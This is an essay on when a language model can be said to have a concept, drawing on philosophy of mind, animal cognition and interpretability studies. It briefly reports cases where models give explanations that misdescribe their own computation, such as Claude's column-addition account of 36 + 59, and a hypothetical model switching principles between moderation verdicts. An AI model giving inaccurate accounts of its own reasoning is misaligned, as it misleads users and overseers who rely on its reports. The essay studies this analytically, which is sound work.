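# When a Language Model Can Be Said to Have a Concept, and What Its Own Explanations Show

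## What it means to say that a system has a concept

A concept is what a thinker uses to think about a thing or a kind of thing, such as a particular person, birds, division or justice. Someone with the concept of a bird can tell birds from bats, store new facts about birds and wonder whether birds dream. Philosophers and psychologists have long asked what it takes for animals, infants and patients with brain injuries, as well as healthy adults, to have a concept. The question now comes up for large language models, the computer programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They write haiku, add numbers and decline requests that they classify as harmful, so people say that a model "has the concept" of a haiku, of addition or of harm.

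In a 2022 survey of language-processing researchers, cited in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), about half agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense. Models have improved a lot since then, but that alone can't settle the question, because researchers disagree partly about what it means to have a concept. The recorded talk *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* (2026) adds that current models succeed and fail in patterns unlike those of any naturally intelligent system. If so, it is unclear how well tests designed for children or animals apply to them.

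### Three views of what a concept is

The entry on concepts in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, by Eric Margolis and Stephen Laurence, describes three main views. The default view in cognitive science is that a concept is a mental representation, a physical item in the thinker's head that stands for something and serves as a part of thoughts. Suppose Sue believes that Dave is taller than Cathy and that Cathy is taller than Ben. On this view, her beliefs contain symbols for the three people and for the relation *taller*, and the arrangement of those symbols leads her to conclude that Dave is taller than Ben. The main argument for the view is that a stock of reusable parts would explain how people can think an unlimited number of thoughts. Many theorists add that the parts must recombine freely, a condition that the philosopher Gareth Evans called the generality constraint.

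Other philosophers, among them Michael Dummett and Anthony Kenny, hold that a concept is an ability. On this view, having the concept of a cat means being able to tell cats from other things and draw certain inferences about them. Dummett objects that inner symbols need interpreting too. If someone understands the word "cat" by linking it to a mental symbol, we still have to ask what makes that symbol mean *cat*, and the regress has no obvious end. Defenders of representations answer that abilities need explaining, and that the best explanation will probably involve representations. Daniel Dennett's counterexample is a chess program. It can make sense to say that the program thinks it should get its queen out early, even though nothing in it represents that thought.

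On the remaining view, a concept is an abstract object: the meaning of a word or phrase, which philosophers following Gottlob Frege call a sense. A sense presents its object in a particular way. "George Orwell" and "Eric Blair" name the same man, but a reader can be surprised to learn this because the names present him differently. Christopher Peacocke, who defends this view, points out that there may be concepts no human will ever acquire, which sounds odd if concepts are items in people's heads. Those who think concepts are in the head reply that a type of representation can exist without anyone having an instance of it. The abstract-object view is weakest in explaining how thinkers relate to senses, because senses have no causes or effects and "grasping" them is a metaphor that still needs explaining.

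These views can be combined, but the choice among them affects what counts as evidence that a language model has a concept. If concepts are representations, a model could behave perfectly and still lack one, so researchers have to look inside it. If concepts are abilities, whether a model has one depends only on what it can do across a wide enough range of cases, and findings about its internals are useful mainly for predicting what it would do in cases that haven't been tested. If concepts are senses, the relevant evidence depends on what a thinker must do or be like to grasp a given sense, which defenders of this view need to explain.

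### Word, definition and conception

Having a concept is different from having the word. One word can express several concepts. For example, "school" can mean a building that burns down or an institution with strict discipline. An animal may also have concepts without having any words. Some birds that hide food retrieve the most perishable items first, and birds that have stolen food will move their own stores if another bird watched them hide it. Many researchers explain this behavior by saying that the birds represent kinds of food and places, though some philosophers would not call such representations concepts. A language model, by contrast, may use a word without having the concept. It has processed trillions of words, so putting "haiku" in the right place in a sentence is only weak evidence that it has the concept.

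Having a concept is also different from having a definition. According to the classical theory in philosophy, a concept is a definition, so the concept *bachelor* consists of *unmarried* and *man*. But philosophers presumably all have the concept of knowledge, even though they have not agreed on how to define it. Edmund Gettier challenged the standard definition, justified true belief, in 1963, and dozens of papers since then have not produced an agreed replacement. The classical theory also doesn't explain why people are quicker to judge that an apple is a fruit than that a plum is.

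People associate a large and untidy body of information with a concept, which Shea (2024), in *Concepts*, an entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, calls a conception. It includes typical features, remembered examples, bits of theory, images and feelings, and people draw on different parts of it at different times. A hunter and a pet owner use the same concept to think about birds, but they have rather different conceptions. A conception can also contain serious mistakes. Someone who believes that arthritis occurs in muscles is still thinking about arthritis, which is why a doctor can correct them.

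Machine-learning researchers usually work with a narrower notion of a concept. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) describes a concept as a compressible system of rules for generating or classifying many instances. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a set of rules that describe objects, which includes *haiku* but excludes the fact that Abraham Lincoln was born in 1809. This rule-based view is close to the classical theory. It works well enough for a haiku or a rhyme scheme, which can be checked against a rule, but less well for harm, because people who share that concept often disagree about cases. A model that disagrees with a test writer about a borderline case may just have a different conception of harm.

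### How a language model works

A language model is an artificial neural network, a program made of layers of simple units whose connections each have a numerical weight. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that might come next. To write, it produces one token, adds it to the text and repeats. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes two stages of training. In pretraining, developers run the network over a very large body of text and code, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the predictions. In posttraining, they train it further on example conversations and on human rankings of its responses, so that it answers questions rather than just continuing text.

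The network converts each token into a long list of numbers. Each layer then updates these lists with information from other tokens, so that in "The student chose the class because it was easy" the numbers for "it" come to reflect its link to "class". Researchers can record and alter these numbers, which are the model's internal activity. They have found directions in them, called features, that respond to one particular thing or property. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) gives the example of a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge.

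None of this shows by itself that a model lacks concepts. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that a system trained to predict tokens does nothing else. The training objective explains what shaped the network, but researchers have to study the network to find out what it computes as a result.

### Performance and competence

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, use a distinction from linguistics and psychology between performance and competence. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour meets some standard of success on a task, and competence is its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. They illustrate the difference with a student who passes an exam by cheating, without knowing the subject, and another who knows the subject well but panics and fails.

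A model that has memorised a giant table of sums comes closest to a cheating student. It would do well on sums in the table and fail on others. Millière and Rathkopf argue that a network that had learned a general procedure for addition would be competent, even if no human adds that way. This seems right, because the table lacks generality, and a resemblance to human arithmetic would not supply it.

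A model may fail a test for reasons other than lacking the concept. Some language models notoriously miscounted the letters in "strawberry", but the word may reach the model as the three tokens "str", "aw" and "berry", and *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) compares the failure to a limit of perception more than of thought. The wording of a test can also cause failures. Millière and Rathkopf discuss an experiment by Hu and Frank on whether models are sensitive to grammar. Asking a model which of "every child has studied" and "every child have studied" is the better sentence often gave worse results than comparing the probabilities it assigned to the two, because the question also tested the skill of making explicit judgements about grammar.

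One could easily excuse every failure this way. Millière and Rathkopf propose asking whether the cause of a failure lies in the parts of the system that explain its successes. If it lies elsewhere, the failure is weak evidence against competence. The test is sensible, but applying it requires some knowledge of the mechanism, which often nobody has.

Rhyme is a harder case than "strawberry". In *Training Data Size Sensitivity in Unsupervised Rhyme Recognition* (2026), language models were worse at finding the rhymes in poems than RhymeTagger, a specialised program. They often missed rhymes with different spellings, such as "praise" and "days", and sometimes grouped words whose endings only look similar, such as "she", "blue", "glide" and "alone". Yet language models write rhymed verse well. Applying a concept therefore involves several skills (classifying, producing, correcting, reasoning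 about an instance), and a model can have some without others. The input may again explain the errors, since the model receives spelling and no sound. But rhyme is a matter of sound, so a system that goes by spelling may have only a related concept that usually gives the same answers.

### Four things called explaining

In an ABAB stanza, the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. Mancoridis and colleagues asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to explain the scheme, and it gave a clear and correct explanation. It then failed to produce a rhyme when it had to write in the scheme, but when asked, it recognised that its words didn't rhyme. Models are much better now, so the example doesn't show what they can do in 2026. But the combination is odd, and the researchers say no human would show it. It raises the question of what the correct explanation told us about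 the model. The answer depends on what one means by an explanation, and the word has at least four possible meanings here.

GPT-4o defined the ABAB rhyme scheme. Its definition is a statement about poetry, so anyone who knows about verse can check it without knowing anything about the model.

Suppose a model has sorted twenty stanzas into ABAB and other schemes, and a user asks what rule it followed. The answer "I checked whether alternate lines rhyme" is a **stated rule**, a claim about how the model sorted those stanzas. It could be false even if its definition of ABAB is correct, for instance if the model went by spelling and counted "love" and "move" as a rhyme. One way to check such a claim is to apply the stated rule to the same items and see whether it gives the same sorting. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) describes using this check on GPT-4 with an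 invented category. A mismatch shows that the model did not consistently follow the rule it stated, but a match is weaker evidence that it did, because two different rules can agree on all twenty stanzas.

A user might instead ask about a single stanza and be told that it isn't ABAB because the second line ends in "stone" and the fourth in "river". *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) defends giving reasons of this sort. It argues that the complaint that language models "cannot explain themselves" assumes that explaining means listing the internal activity behind an answer, when people want reasons that make the answer make sense. That is a fair point, since nobody expects critics to explain their judgments by describing their neurons. Still, a reason can be true and support the verdict without having helped produce it, although people who hear "because" tend to assume that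 it did. The model might have reached the verdict because the user hinted at it.

Finally, a **process report**, such as "I picked the rhyme word before I wrote the line," is a claim about the model's computation, and checking it requires looking inside the model. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Claude 3.5 Haiku had to continue the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Before it began the next line, its internal activity already represented "rabbit", the word that would end that line. When the researchers suppressed that representation, the line ended in "habit", and when they inserted one for "green", it ended in "green". Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, found similar planning in 23 smaller, openly available models. Changing the activity at a single token near the end of the first line changed the rhyme in the second,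 along with the words leading up to it. In these cases, a model would be right to say that it planned its rhymes rather than choosing the last word on reaching it, but a reader could not learn this from any definition of ABAB.

An explanation can justify an answer and still misdescribe how the answer was produced. When asked how it got 95 from 36 + 59, Claude said it added the columns and carried the one. That is an acceptable reason to believe the answer, but it isn't how Claude computed it. Anthropic's researchers found that one pathway estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit.

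All four are self-explanations, meaning a model's own statements about a concept or how it uses one, but only the stated rule and the process report describe the model. *Position* (2026) sorts model self-descriptions by their object (internal mechanisms, behaviour, uncertainty or weights), a scheme that doesn't cover definitions and reasons. An explanation is faithful if it matches what actually produced the answer and plausible if it convinces a reader, and separate tests are needed to tell the two apart. Faithful explanations may also require training. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained models specifically to give process reports, using measurements of the models' internal activity as the correct answers.

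### What depends on the attribution

People who say that a model has the concept of harm usually plan to rely on it for something, and their evidence is often a test score. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that exams work for people because human misunderstandings are few and regular. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions can expose the mistake. A model's mistakes may not be so regular. The tests themselves are also often poorly validated. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks, the standard tests for language models. About 78% of the benchmark articles defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, and only 53% of the articles gave evidence that the test measured what it was supposed to.

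People also use attributions to predict what a system can do. In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) warns that when a word like "reasoning" is applied to a model, people infer the whole set of related abilities they would expect in a person. He doubts that it is clear what it would mean for a model to have such an ability internally, and thinks the value of these words is in describing and predicting what models do. Even on that view, a wrong attribution can lead to wrong predictions. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024) studies how people generalise from one answer to the next. For example, someone who sees a model solve college physics problems may well expect it to manage elementary mathematics. The paper points out that a model can outperform another on every question and still be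 less effective in use, if its successes lead people to trust it with questions it can't answer.

Models also make statements about themselves. Suppose a company uses a model to flag harmful messages, and the model says it flagged one because it contained a threat. A moderator can read the message to check whether it contains a threat. An engineer who wants to know which messages the model will flag next week needs a stated rule that fits the model's behaviour. Someone worried that the sender's dialect influenced the verdict can't rule that out by finding a real threat in the message.

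## Correct use in new cases and new combinations

An engineer who wants to know which messages a model will flag next week is asking how it will treat messages that nobody has written yet. If a concept is an ability, this is the right kind of question, because the ability has to extend to cases the thinker has never met. Michael Dummett, who defended the ability view, was willing to apply this standard to machines in 1976. He thought that a robot that behaved in all the ways essential to speaking a language would deserve as much credit for knowing the language as a human speaker, however different its insides were.

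A system can have an ability without using it. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block distinguished dispositions from capacities. A disposition is what a system will do in response to a given input, while a capacity is what it would do if certain internal conditions also held, such as having working muscles or a reason to respond. A paralysed person keeps the capacity to answer questions sensibly but has lost the disposition. Similarly, a model trained to decline requests for insulting verse no longer writes insulting limericks but may still have the capacity, so we can learn little from its refusals about whether it has the concept.

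The ability view is therefore more plausible when it is about capacities, but it is also harder to test, because testing it requires deciding which changes to a model bring out an ability it already had and which give it a new one. Rewording the prompt seems to bring out an existing ability and training on ten thousand limericks seems to add a new one, but many cases in between are unclear.

### Allen's conditions for animals

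Researchers who study animals have had to look for concepts in creatures that can't answer questions. Allen (1999), in *Animal Concepts Revisited*, proposes that we may reasonably credit an organism with a concept of X, such as *tree*, when it:

1. systematically discriminates some Xs from some non-Xs;
2. can detect some of its own mistakes in telling them apart; and
3. can learn to tell them apart better because it detects those mistakes.

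The first condition is too easy to meet, so it isn't enough. Robert Brandom's parrot, trained to squawk "red" at red things, would meet it. So would ants that carry dead nestmates out of the nest. They respond only to an acid that corpses give off and can't tell a corpse from a living ant with the acid on it, so we needn't suppose they have a concept of death.

Vervet monkeys are a better candidate. They give different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes, and the other monkeys respond by climbing trees, hiding in bushes or standing up to search the grass. Young vervets sometimes give the wrong call but get better over time. Allen argues that a creature can detect its own error only if it has some internal standard to compare with what it currently perceives, and that this standard is worth calling a concept. He acknowledges that researchers have not thoroughly studied the second and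 third conditions. The vervets' improvement might have another cause, such as better eyesight.

A language model would meet the first condition if it sorted new examples well above chance on a test that varied the superficial cues. If every haiku in a test has three lines and every other poem has four, a model could get full marks by counting lines.

The second condition requires more care, because a model may withdraw an answer just because a user questions it. Suppose a model classifies 100 stanzas, gets 20 wrong, and is then asked "Are you sure?" about all 100. If it withdraws 15 of the 20 wrong answers and 8 of the 80 right ones, it is detecting errors. If it withdraws 15 of the wrong answers and 60 of the right ones, it is withdrawing three-quarters of its answers whether or not they are correct. GPT-4o's failed ABAB stanza provides at least a little evidence that it meets this condition,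 since the model recognised afterwards that the words didn't rhyme.

The third condition does not fit language models well. A deployed chatbot's weights usually stay fixed, so it can improve within a conversation but loses the improvement when the next one starts. Developers can also retrain a model on answers that it has marked as wrong. To show that error detection caused any gain, they would need to compare the model with a copy that received the same amount of extra training on randomly chosen answers. If the first model improved more, it would meet the condition, although its learning would depend on a training process that the developers run. Failing the condition should not count for much, because a person with severe amnesia may be unable to learn anything more about birds and still have the concept of a bird.

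Allen would agree, because he offers the conditions as good evidence and not as an account of what a concept is. He compares them to a victim's blood on someone's socks, which is good evidence of murder although socks have nothing to do with what murder is. The comparison is not quite right, because we know what murder is before we look at the evidence, whereas people disagree about what it would be for an animal or a model to have a concept. Saying that error correction is enough to justify attributing a concept already takes a side in that disagreement.

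### Plus and quus

All of these tests use a finite number of cases, but a concept like addition covers infinitely many. Saul Kripke built a famous sceptical argument on this gap in a 1982 book on Ludwig Wittgenstein, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets out the debate that followed. Suppose that Jones has never added numbers as large as 57. Asked for 68 + 57, she answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant another function, quus:

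- x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57;
- x quus y = 5, otherwise.

Every sum Jones has ever done fits both functions. If she meant quus, the answer that accords with her past usage is 5. The suggestion is crazy, as Kripke says, but some fact about Jones ought to make it false. The sceptic lets her consult every fact about her past behaviour and her mind, with perfect memory, and claims that none of them makes the suggestion false.

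If Jones says that she was following a general instruction, such as counting out two heaps, pushing them together and counting the result, the sceptic can give "count" a deviant meaning too, because she has also applied that word only finitely often. If she says that plus is simpler than quus, she gives a reason to prefer one hypothesis about what she meant, but she doesn't identify the fact that the hypotheses are about.

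The reply closest to the ability view is that Jones means plus because she is disposed to answer with the sum, including for questions nobody has asked her. This deals with the case of 68 + 57, but it faces three further problems.

One objection is that dispositions are also finite. Some numbers are so long that Jones would die before she finished reading them, so the sceptic can redefine quus to differ from plus only for those numbers. Simon Blackburn replies that ordinary dispositions also extend to cases that will never arise. A glass is disposed to break if struck on a planet near Alpha Centauri, even though it would decay long before it got there. Paul Boghossian answers that the glass could be struck there while remaining the same kind of glass, but Jones would need something like a brain the size of the universe to add the longest numbers. With a brain that size she could also beat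 Magnus Carlsen at chess, but nobody takes this to show she has the potential to be world champion.

The second problem is how to account for error. If Smith always forgets to carry, he answers 28 to 19 + 19. We want to say that he means plus and has made a mistake. But if his dispositions settle what he means, he means a function for which 28 is correct. The third problem is that meaning plus seems to settle what Jones *should* answer, while a disposition settles only what she *would* answer. Philosophers disagree about whether meaning is normative in this way, so the third problem is less secure than the other two.

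Kripke's solution, which he offers on Wittgenstein's behalf, is to stop looking for a fact about Jones that makes it true that she means addition. Instead, we say that she means addition when her answers agree with ours often enough and her mistakes aren't bizarre. This practice is useful because it helps us, for example, buy five apples from grocers who count as we do. Critics object that the solution undermines itself, because if there are no facts about what anyone means, it is hard to see how there could be facts about when it is correct to say that Jones means addition. Other philosophers hold that meaning addition is a basic fact about a person that we shouldn't expect to explain in other terms.

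Kripke's argument applies to people as much as to language models, so a critic who uses it to deny that a model has the concept of addition must also deny that mathematicians have it. The argument gives no reason to think that there are basic facts about what people mean but not about what models mean, though the critic could still claim this.

Kripke also considers whether a machine could embody the addition function. He replies that machines break down, and that what counts as a breakdown depends on what the designer intended. That reply works differently for a language model, because nobody designed the procedure it uses to add. Its developers intended it to give correct answers, but we can't tell from that whether a wrong answer is a breakdown in an addition procedure or the normal output of some other procedure.

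The argument does point to a practical problem with models, because the rival rules aren't always far-fetched. A network might have learned a rule that works for numbers of the lengths common in its training text but fails for longer ones. Puzzles such as ARC, which ask a solver to infer a rule from a few examples, face the same difficulty when a second rule fits the examples. A few well-chosen questions (keystones) can be enough to test a person, because people misunderstand in a limited number of ways, but testers of a model have to think of the plausible rival rules and choose items for which those rules give different answers.

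Errors can help show which rule a model is following. If a model answers 28 to 19 + 19, then adds the numbers again by counting up and withdraws the 28, it is treating addition as the standard for its answer. If it adds fifteen-digit numbers correctly but fails on thirty-digit ones, a tester can let it write out the columns. Success on the longer sums would then suggest that it had a general procedure but lacked the working space to apply it, as people do in mental arithmetic. These corrections are also finite behaviour, so some version of quus fits them too, as Kripke's sceptic would point out. But a tester choosing between addition and forgetting to carry doesn't have to refute every version of quus.

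### Right answers from a lookup table

Block argues that even correct answers in every case, which would leave no rival rule, aren't enough. He is arguing against the idea behind the Turing test, in which a human judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Human judges are too easy to fool. Joseph Weizenbaum's program from the 1960s imitated a psychiatrist with a few tricks, such as replying to any sentence containing "father" with a question about the user's father. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Block therefore drops the judge and considers a stronger standard, the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks.

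Block then describes a machine that meets the standard. English has a finite number of words, so two people could type only finitely many conversations in an hour. A very large team of programmers lists all the conversations in which one party responds sensibly, perhaps by working out what his imaginary Aunt Bertha would say. When a user types sentence A, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. When the user replies with C, it finds the conversations that begin with A, B, C and prints the fourth sentence of one of them. It continues like this for the hour.

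The machine only searches a list, and Block says that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it. The same reasoning applies to a single concept. A table containing every stanza anyone could type in an hour, each marked ABAB or not, would classify them all correctly, but it would be odd to say that the table had the concept of a rhyme scheme.

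Some people reply that Block has just redefined "intelligent", since we normally judge intelligence by what people do. Block answers with the example of a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. He plays brilliantly, but once we learn his method, we stop treating his games as evidence of his intelligence. This suggests that our ordinary concept of intelligence already allows that performance can mislead.

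Block's argument rules out one kind of process and leaves open how many other kinds would suffice for intelligence. He denies that it rules out every machine, because somebody built it, or every creature that thinks differently from us, as others worry. He says a machine that learned and solved problems by general methods would have intelligence of its own, even if its makers gave it the methods. He also says that if Martians traded with us and wrote for our journals, it would be chauvinistic to call them unintelligent because their psychology differed from ours.

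The paper *Behaviorism and psychologism* accepts that Block's machine lacks intelligence but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour, not its internal process. This would save the ability view, which could say that the machine lacks some relevant ability. One candidate is the ability to respond to change. The machine can't discuss news that broke after its programmers finished, and Block accepts this limitation because an intelligent castaway wouldn't know the news either. But a castaway can learn the news when somebody explains it, and can still use it the next day. Block would probably reply that the programmers could have listed conversations in which a user explains the news. A long enough list would cover any length of time, so this objection doesn't seem to succeed against a machine that is possible only in principle.

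Correct use in new cases is much stronger evidence against stored answers when the machine is one that somebody could build. If a user had only 1,000 possible remarks at each turn, a conversation with twenty user turns would have 10^60 versions, and the Earth contains only about 10^50 atoms. Similarly, there are roughly 10^40 ways to pair two twenty-digit numbers, so a table with a trillion entries would hold about one pair in 10^28. A model that reliably adds random pairs of that length is not looking up stored sums. More generally, if a system has stored a fraction f of the cases and fails on the rest, its chance of passing n randomly chosen items is f^n. With half the cases stored and twenty items, that is about one in a million.

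These calculations assume that the items are random. A tester who takes haiku from a well-known anthology is choosing the poems most likely to be in the training text. The calculations also rule out only the storage of complete answers one by one. Children learn column addition by memorising the hundred sums of two single digits and a procedure for carrying, and nobody says this prevents them from having the concept of addition. Block's machine, by contrast, cannot use its stored items to deal with something that isn't on the list. So it is more useful to ask how large a model's stored pieces are and how freely it can combine them than to ask whether it stores anything.

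### The generality constraint

Gareth Evans's generality constraint is a condition of this sort on thoughts. Let *a* and *b* stand for things and F and G for properties. The constraint says that, for any thinker T:

if T can think that *a* is F and T can think that *b* is G, then T can think that *a* is G and T can think that *b* is F.

Someone who can think that the soup is cold and that the tea is sweet can also think that the soup is sweet and that the tea is cold. If a creature could think that the soup was cold but could not think the same of the tea, we would have reason to doubt that it had separate concepts of soup and coldness. It might just have a single response to cold soup. A thinker with *m* concepts of things and *n* concepts of properties can form *m* × *n* simple thoughts, so learning one more property adds *m* thoughts. The vervets' alarm calls don't show this structure,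 so a monkey might meet Allen's conditions for the concept of a leopard without giving any evidence that it met Evans's.

Philosophers disagree about how general the constraint should be. Evans restricted it to combinations of the right categories, so on his weaker reading someone who can think that Caesar is bald and that seven is prime doesn't have to be able to think that Caesar is prime. Elisabeth Camp defends the stronger reading, on which the constraint covers every grammatical combination, including absurd ones like "Caesar is a prime number". She first argues that such sentences often have inferential roles. For example, if Caesar is a prime number, then something that crossed the Rubicon is a prime number. Listeners also use these inferences to understand metaphors, such as Macbeth's "Life's but a walking shadow". Camp sees no good reason to deny that a sentence with an inferential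 role has truth conditions, so on her view "Caesar is a prime number" is simply false.

Some philosophers propose a weaker requirement than Evans's. They hold that someone who can think that *a* is F must also be able to think that *a* has a reasonable range of other properties, though not necessarily every property they can think about. Animals that can recombine what they know about food and places, but not much else, could meet this requirement.

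A language model will readily write "Caesar is a prime number", or any other combination, so its writing the sentence is poor evidence on any of these readings. The constraint is about thinking, and Camp's first argument suggests that a better test is what the model infers from the combination. Suppose we tell a model to assume that Caesar is a prime number and ask whether everything that crossed the Rubicon is divisible by four. The correct answer is no, because Caesar crossed it and no prime number is divisible by four. A model that answered this and many equally strange questions correctly would be using its information about Caesar and about prime numbers together.

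### Testing new combinations

In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn used a similar observation against neural networks. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. A system that manipulates symbols needs almost nothing extra to do this, because it can reorder the same symbols. Networks spread information over many numerical weights and have no separate symbols to rearrange, so Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that they were a poor model of human thought. They accepted that a network could in principle be set up to recombine ideas this way, but objected that nothing about networks explained why it would.

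*Explainability Through Systematicity* (Queloz, 2025) describes how this challenge has weakened. For decades, networks did poorly on recombination tasks that symbolic programs handled easily, even after training on huge amounts of data. Then in 2023 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni reported in *Nature* that a network could meet the challenge after training on many small learning problems, which taught it to work out the meanings of new words and combine them. This is good evidence against the claim that no network can recombine what it has learned, but weaker evidence about chatbots, which are trained differently.

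Large language models are harder to test this way because their training text is so large that a combination that looks new to the tester may already be in it. Invented words avoid most of this problem. A researcher could make up twelve words for objects and twelve for actions, which gives 144 possible commands. The researcher could show the model 60 of these with their meanings, so that every word appears several times, and then test it on the other 84. A model that had only stored the commands it saw would do no better than guessing, while one that had learned the words separately should get nearly all of them right. If the model got "dax the wug" right but failed on a longer command made of the same words, the researcher would have found a limit on its ability to recombine words, rather than a word it hadn't learned. Even perfect results would mostly show that the model can recombine words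 it has just learned. They wouldn't show that it can use a concept such as harm just as freely outside the contexts in which that concept usually occurs.

### Queloz's stricter demand

Queloz thinks the debate about networks has drawn attention away from an older, more demanding idea of systematicity. Eighteenth-century philosophers such as Christian Wolff and Immanuel Kant wanted a whole body of thought to form a consistent system that leaves little out, rests on few principles, and has parts that support one another. This kind of systematicity concerns how large numbers of thoughts fit together, while Fodor's concerns the structure of individual thoughts. Queloz calls the task of building networks that aim at this older kind the "hard systematicity challenge".

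A model can satisfy the generality constraint and still apply a concept inconsistently. Suppose it flags "You'll regret this" as harmful, explaining that threats are harmful whoever makes them. Later it allows the same sentence in the same context, explaining that context matters. Each explanation is intelligible and uses the concept of harm in a well-formed thought, but the model seems to use a new principle for each case. Queloz calls this the "If you don't like my principles, I have others" problem.

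Queloz presents this as an ideal of rational thought, which is much more plausible than making it a condition on having concepts. People often contradict themselves without losing the concepts involved. Someone who says on Monday that tomatoes are fruit and on Tuesday that they aren't has contradicted themselves only if "fruit" expresses the same concept on both days. Queloz also argues that how systematic a model needs to be depends on what we want to use it for, which would be strange if a model had to be systematic to have concepts at all.

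Some connection between thoughts may still be necessary. Donald Davidson argued that to have the concept of a cat, a thinker must not only tell cats from other things but also hold many related beliefs, such as that cats are living things and can climb trees. He also held that a thinker must have the concept of a belief, including the idea that beliefs can be false, and that this requires language. This second requirement would deny concepts to every vervet, which many animal researchers reject. But the more modest claim is reasonable. A model that called the same stanza a haiku half the time, with no pattern to its answers, would not be sorting haiku at all, so there would be nothing for a concept of haiku to explain.

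## Whether a text-trained model's concepts are about the world

Even if a model sorts haiku consistently and recombines its words as freely as Evans requires, those words might connect only with other words. This matters little for haiku, which are made of words, but more for rashes. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated the worry in 2020 with a story about a very clever octopus. Coelho Mollo and Millière retell the story and try to answer it in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023). Two English speakers on neighbouring islands exchange messages through an underwater telegraph cable. The octopus taps the cable, learns which signals tend to follow which, then cuts the cable and answers both people itself. Its replies about coconuts may be sensible, but it has no idea that the signal "coconut" has anything to do with coconuts. A model that has learned only from text seems to be in the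 same position.

### Butlin's argument from function

In 2021 the philosopher Patrick Butlin asked whether a system that deals only in text could have the concepts needed to understand a sentence like "I have a rash". It would need a concept that refers to rashes, so Butlin first asks what it takes to represent anything.

On his view, what something represents depends on its function. When someone says "My skin is red" to describe themselves, the sentence has the function of conveying the information that their skin is red. It can do this only if their skin is red, which is why the sentence is true in that case and false otherwise. Similarly, a state inside a system represents red skin if its function is to carry information about red skin.

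A part's function comes from what the whole system is for. For example, an animal that lives on fruit does better if something in its brain tracks ripeness, so tracking ripeness is that part's function. Butlin infers that we can work out roughly what an AI system represents by asking what information it would need for its intended task, though he accepts that such inferences are uncertain.

OpenAI trained GPT-3, its 2020 model, only to predict the next word. GPT-3's function is to produce likely continuations of a text, and for that it needs information about words, such as which ones are in the input and what usually follows them. Butlin concludes that it can represent the word "skin" but not skin itself. A health company's chatbot for assessing patients has a different function, because it fails if its diagnoses are wrong, however natural its sentences are. By far the most likely way for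 it to succeed is to build up an accurate record of the patient's symptoms. Parts of that record therefore have the function of carrying information about skin and rashes, even though the chatbot receives only text. The chatbot would also benefit from using the same parts in new combinations, such as to represent a swollen ankle and then a swollen abdomen, so Butlin thinks it could meet the generality constraint too.

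One objection is that GPT-3 knew things about the world, since it answered 64.3% of the questions in one trivia test correctly with no helpful context in the prompt. Butlin replies that it might give the right predecessor of King John because it represents that John succeeded Richard I, or only because it represents that sentences like "John succeeded Richard I" are common. He prefers the second explanation partly because he expects GPT-3 to repeat common misconceptions. This is a weak reason, because people who learn history from bad books also repeat misconceptions, and they are still thinking about kings. Butlin has a better reply to the claim that GPT-3 gains a function related to the world when people use it to answer questions. He says that what counts is the function that guided the making of the system, just as a dictionary doesn't acquire the function of holding doors open when someone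 props a door with it.

The weakest step in the argument is inferring the content of a system's parts from the function of the whole, because a system might perform a linguistic task by tracking something that isn't linguistic. Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss Othello-GPT, a network that researchers trained only to predict moves in written records of the board game Othello. It developed internal states that encode which squares each player holds. When researchers changed one square from "yours" to "mine" in those states, the predicted moves changed to suit the altered board. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that training favoured these states because tracking the board was an efficient way to predict the records. They expect this to happen only in limited domains, because most text doesn't follow fixed rules as a game does. But one example is enough to show that a linguistic task doesn't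 guarantee purely linguistic content.

### Models trained for more than prediction

Nearly all the language models people now use are trained on conversations and human preferences after they learn to predict text. Coelho Mollo and Millière think this posttraining gives the models' internal states functions that concern the world beyond text. On their account, a state refers to something if it carries information about that thing, however indirectly, and if evolution, learning or training selected it for carrying that information.

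Models meet the information condition fairly easily, because the people who wrote the training text had seen rashes and described them. Most of us know about enriched uranium in the same indirect way. For the selection condition, the paper gives a simplified case in which judges choose the more truthful of two answers. Training then makes the model more likely to give answers like the preferred ones, and it reinforces internal states that help because they track how things are. The model can still give false answers, but these count as mistakes, and not just as unlikely text, because those states have the function of tracking the facts.

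By Butlin's standard, then, current chatbots are more like the medical chatbot than like GPT-3. But a general-purpose chatbot has no single task like diagnosis, and Coelho Mollo and Millière limit their claim to domains where training emphasised accuracy. If trainers checked a model's medical answers but ignored its answers about moths, the model might have states that refer to rashes and none that refer to moths. Judges also reward answers they believe are true, so training can reinforce their misconceptions. This seems to affect the accuracy of the model's states more than what they are about, since the judges were at least trying to assess claims about rashes.

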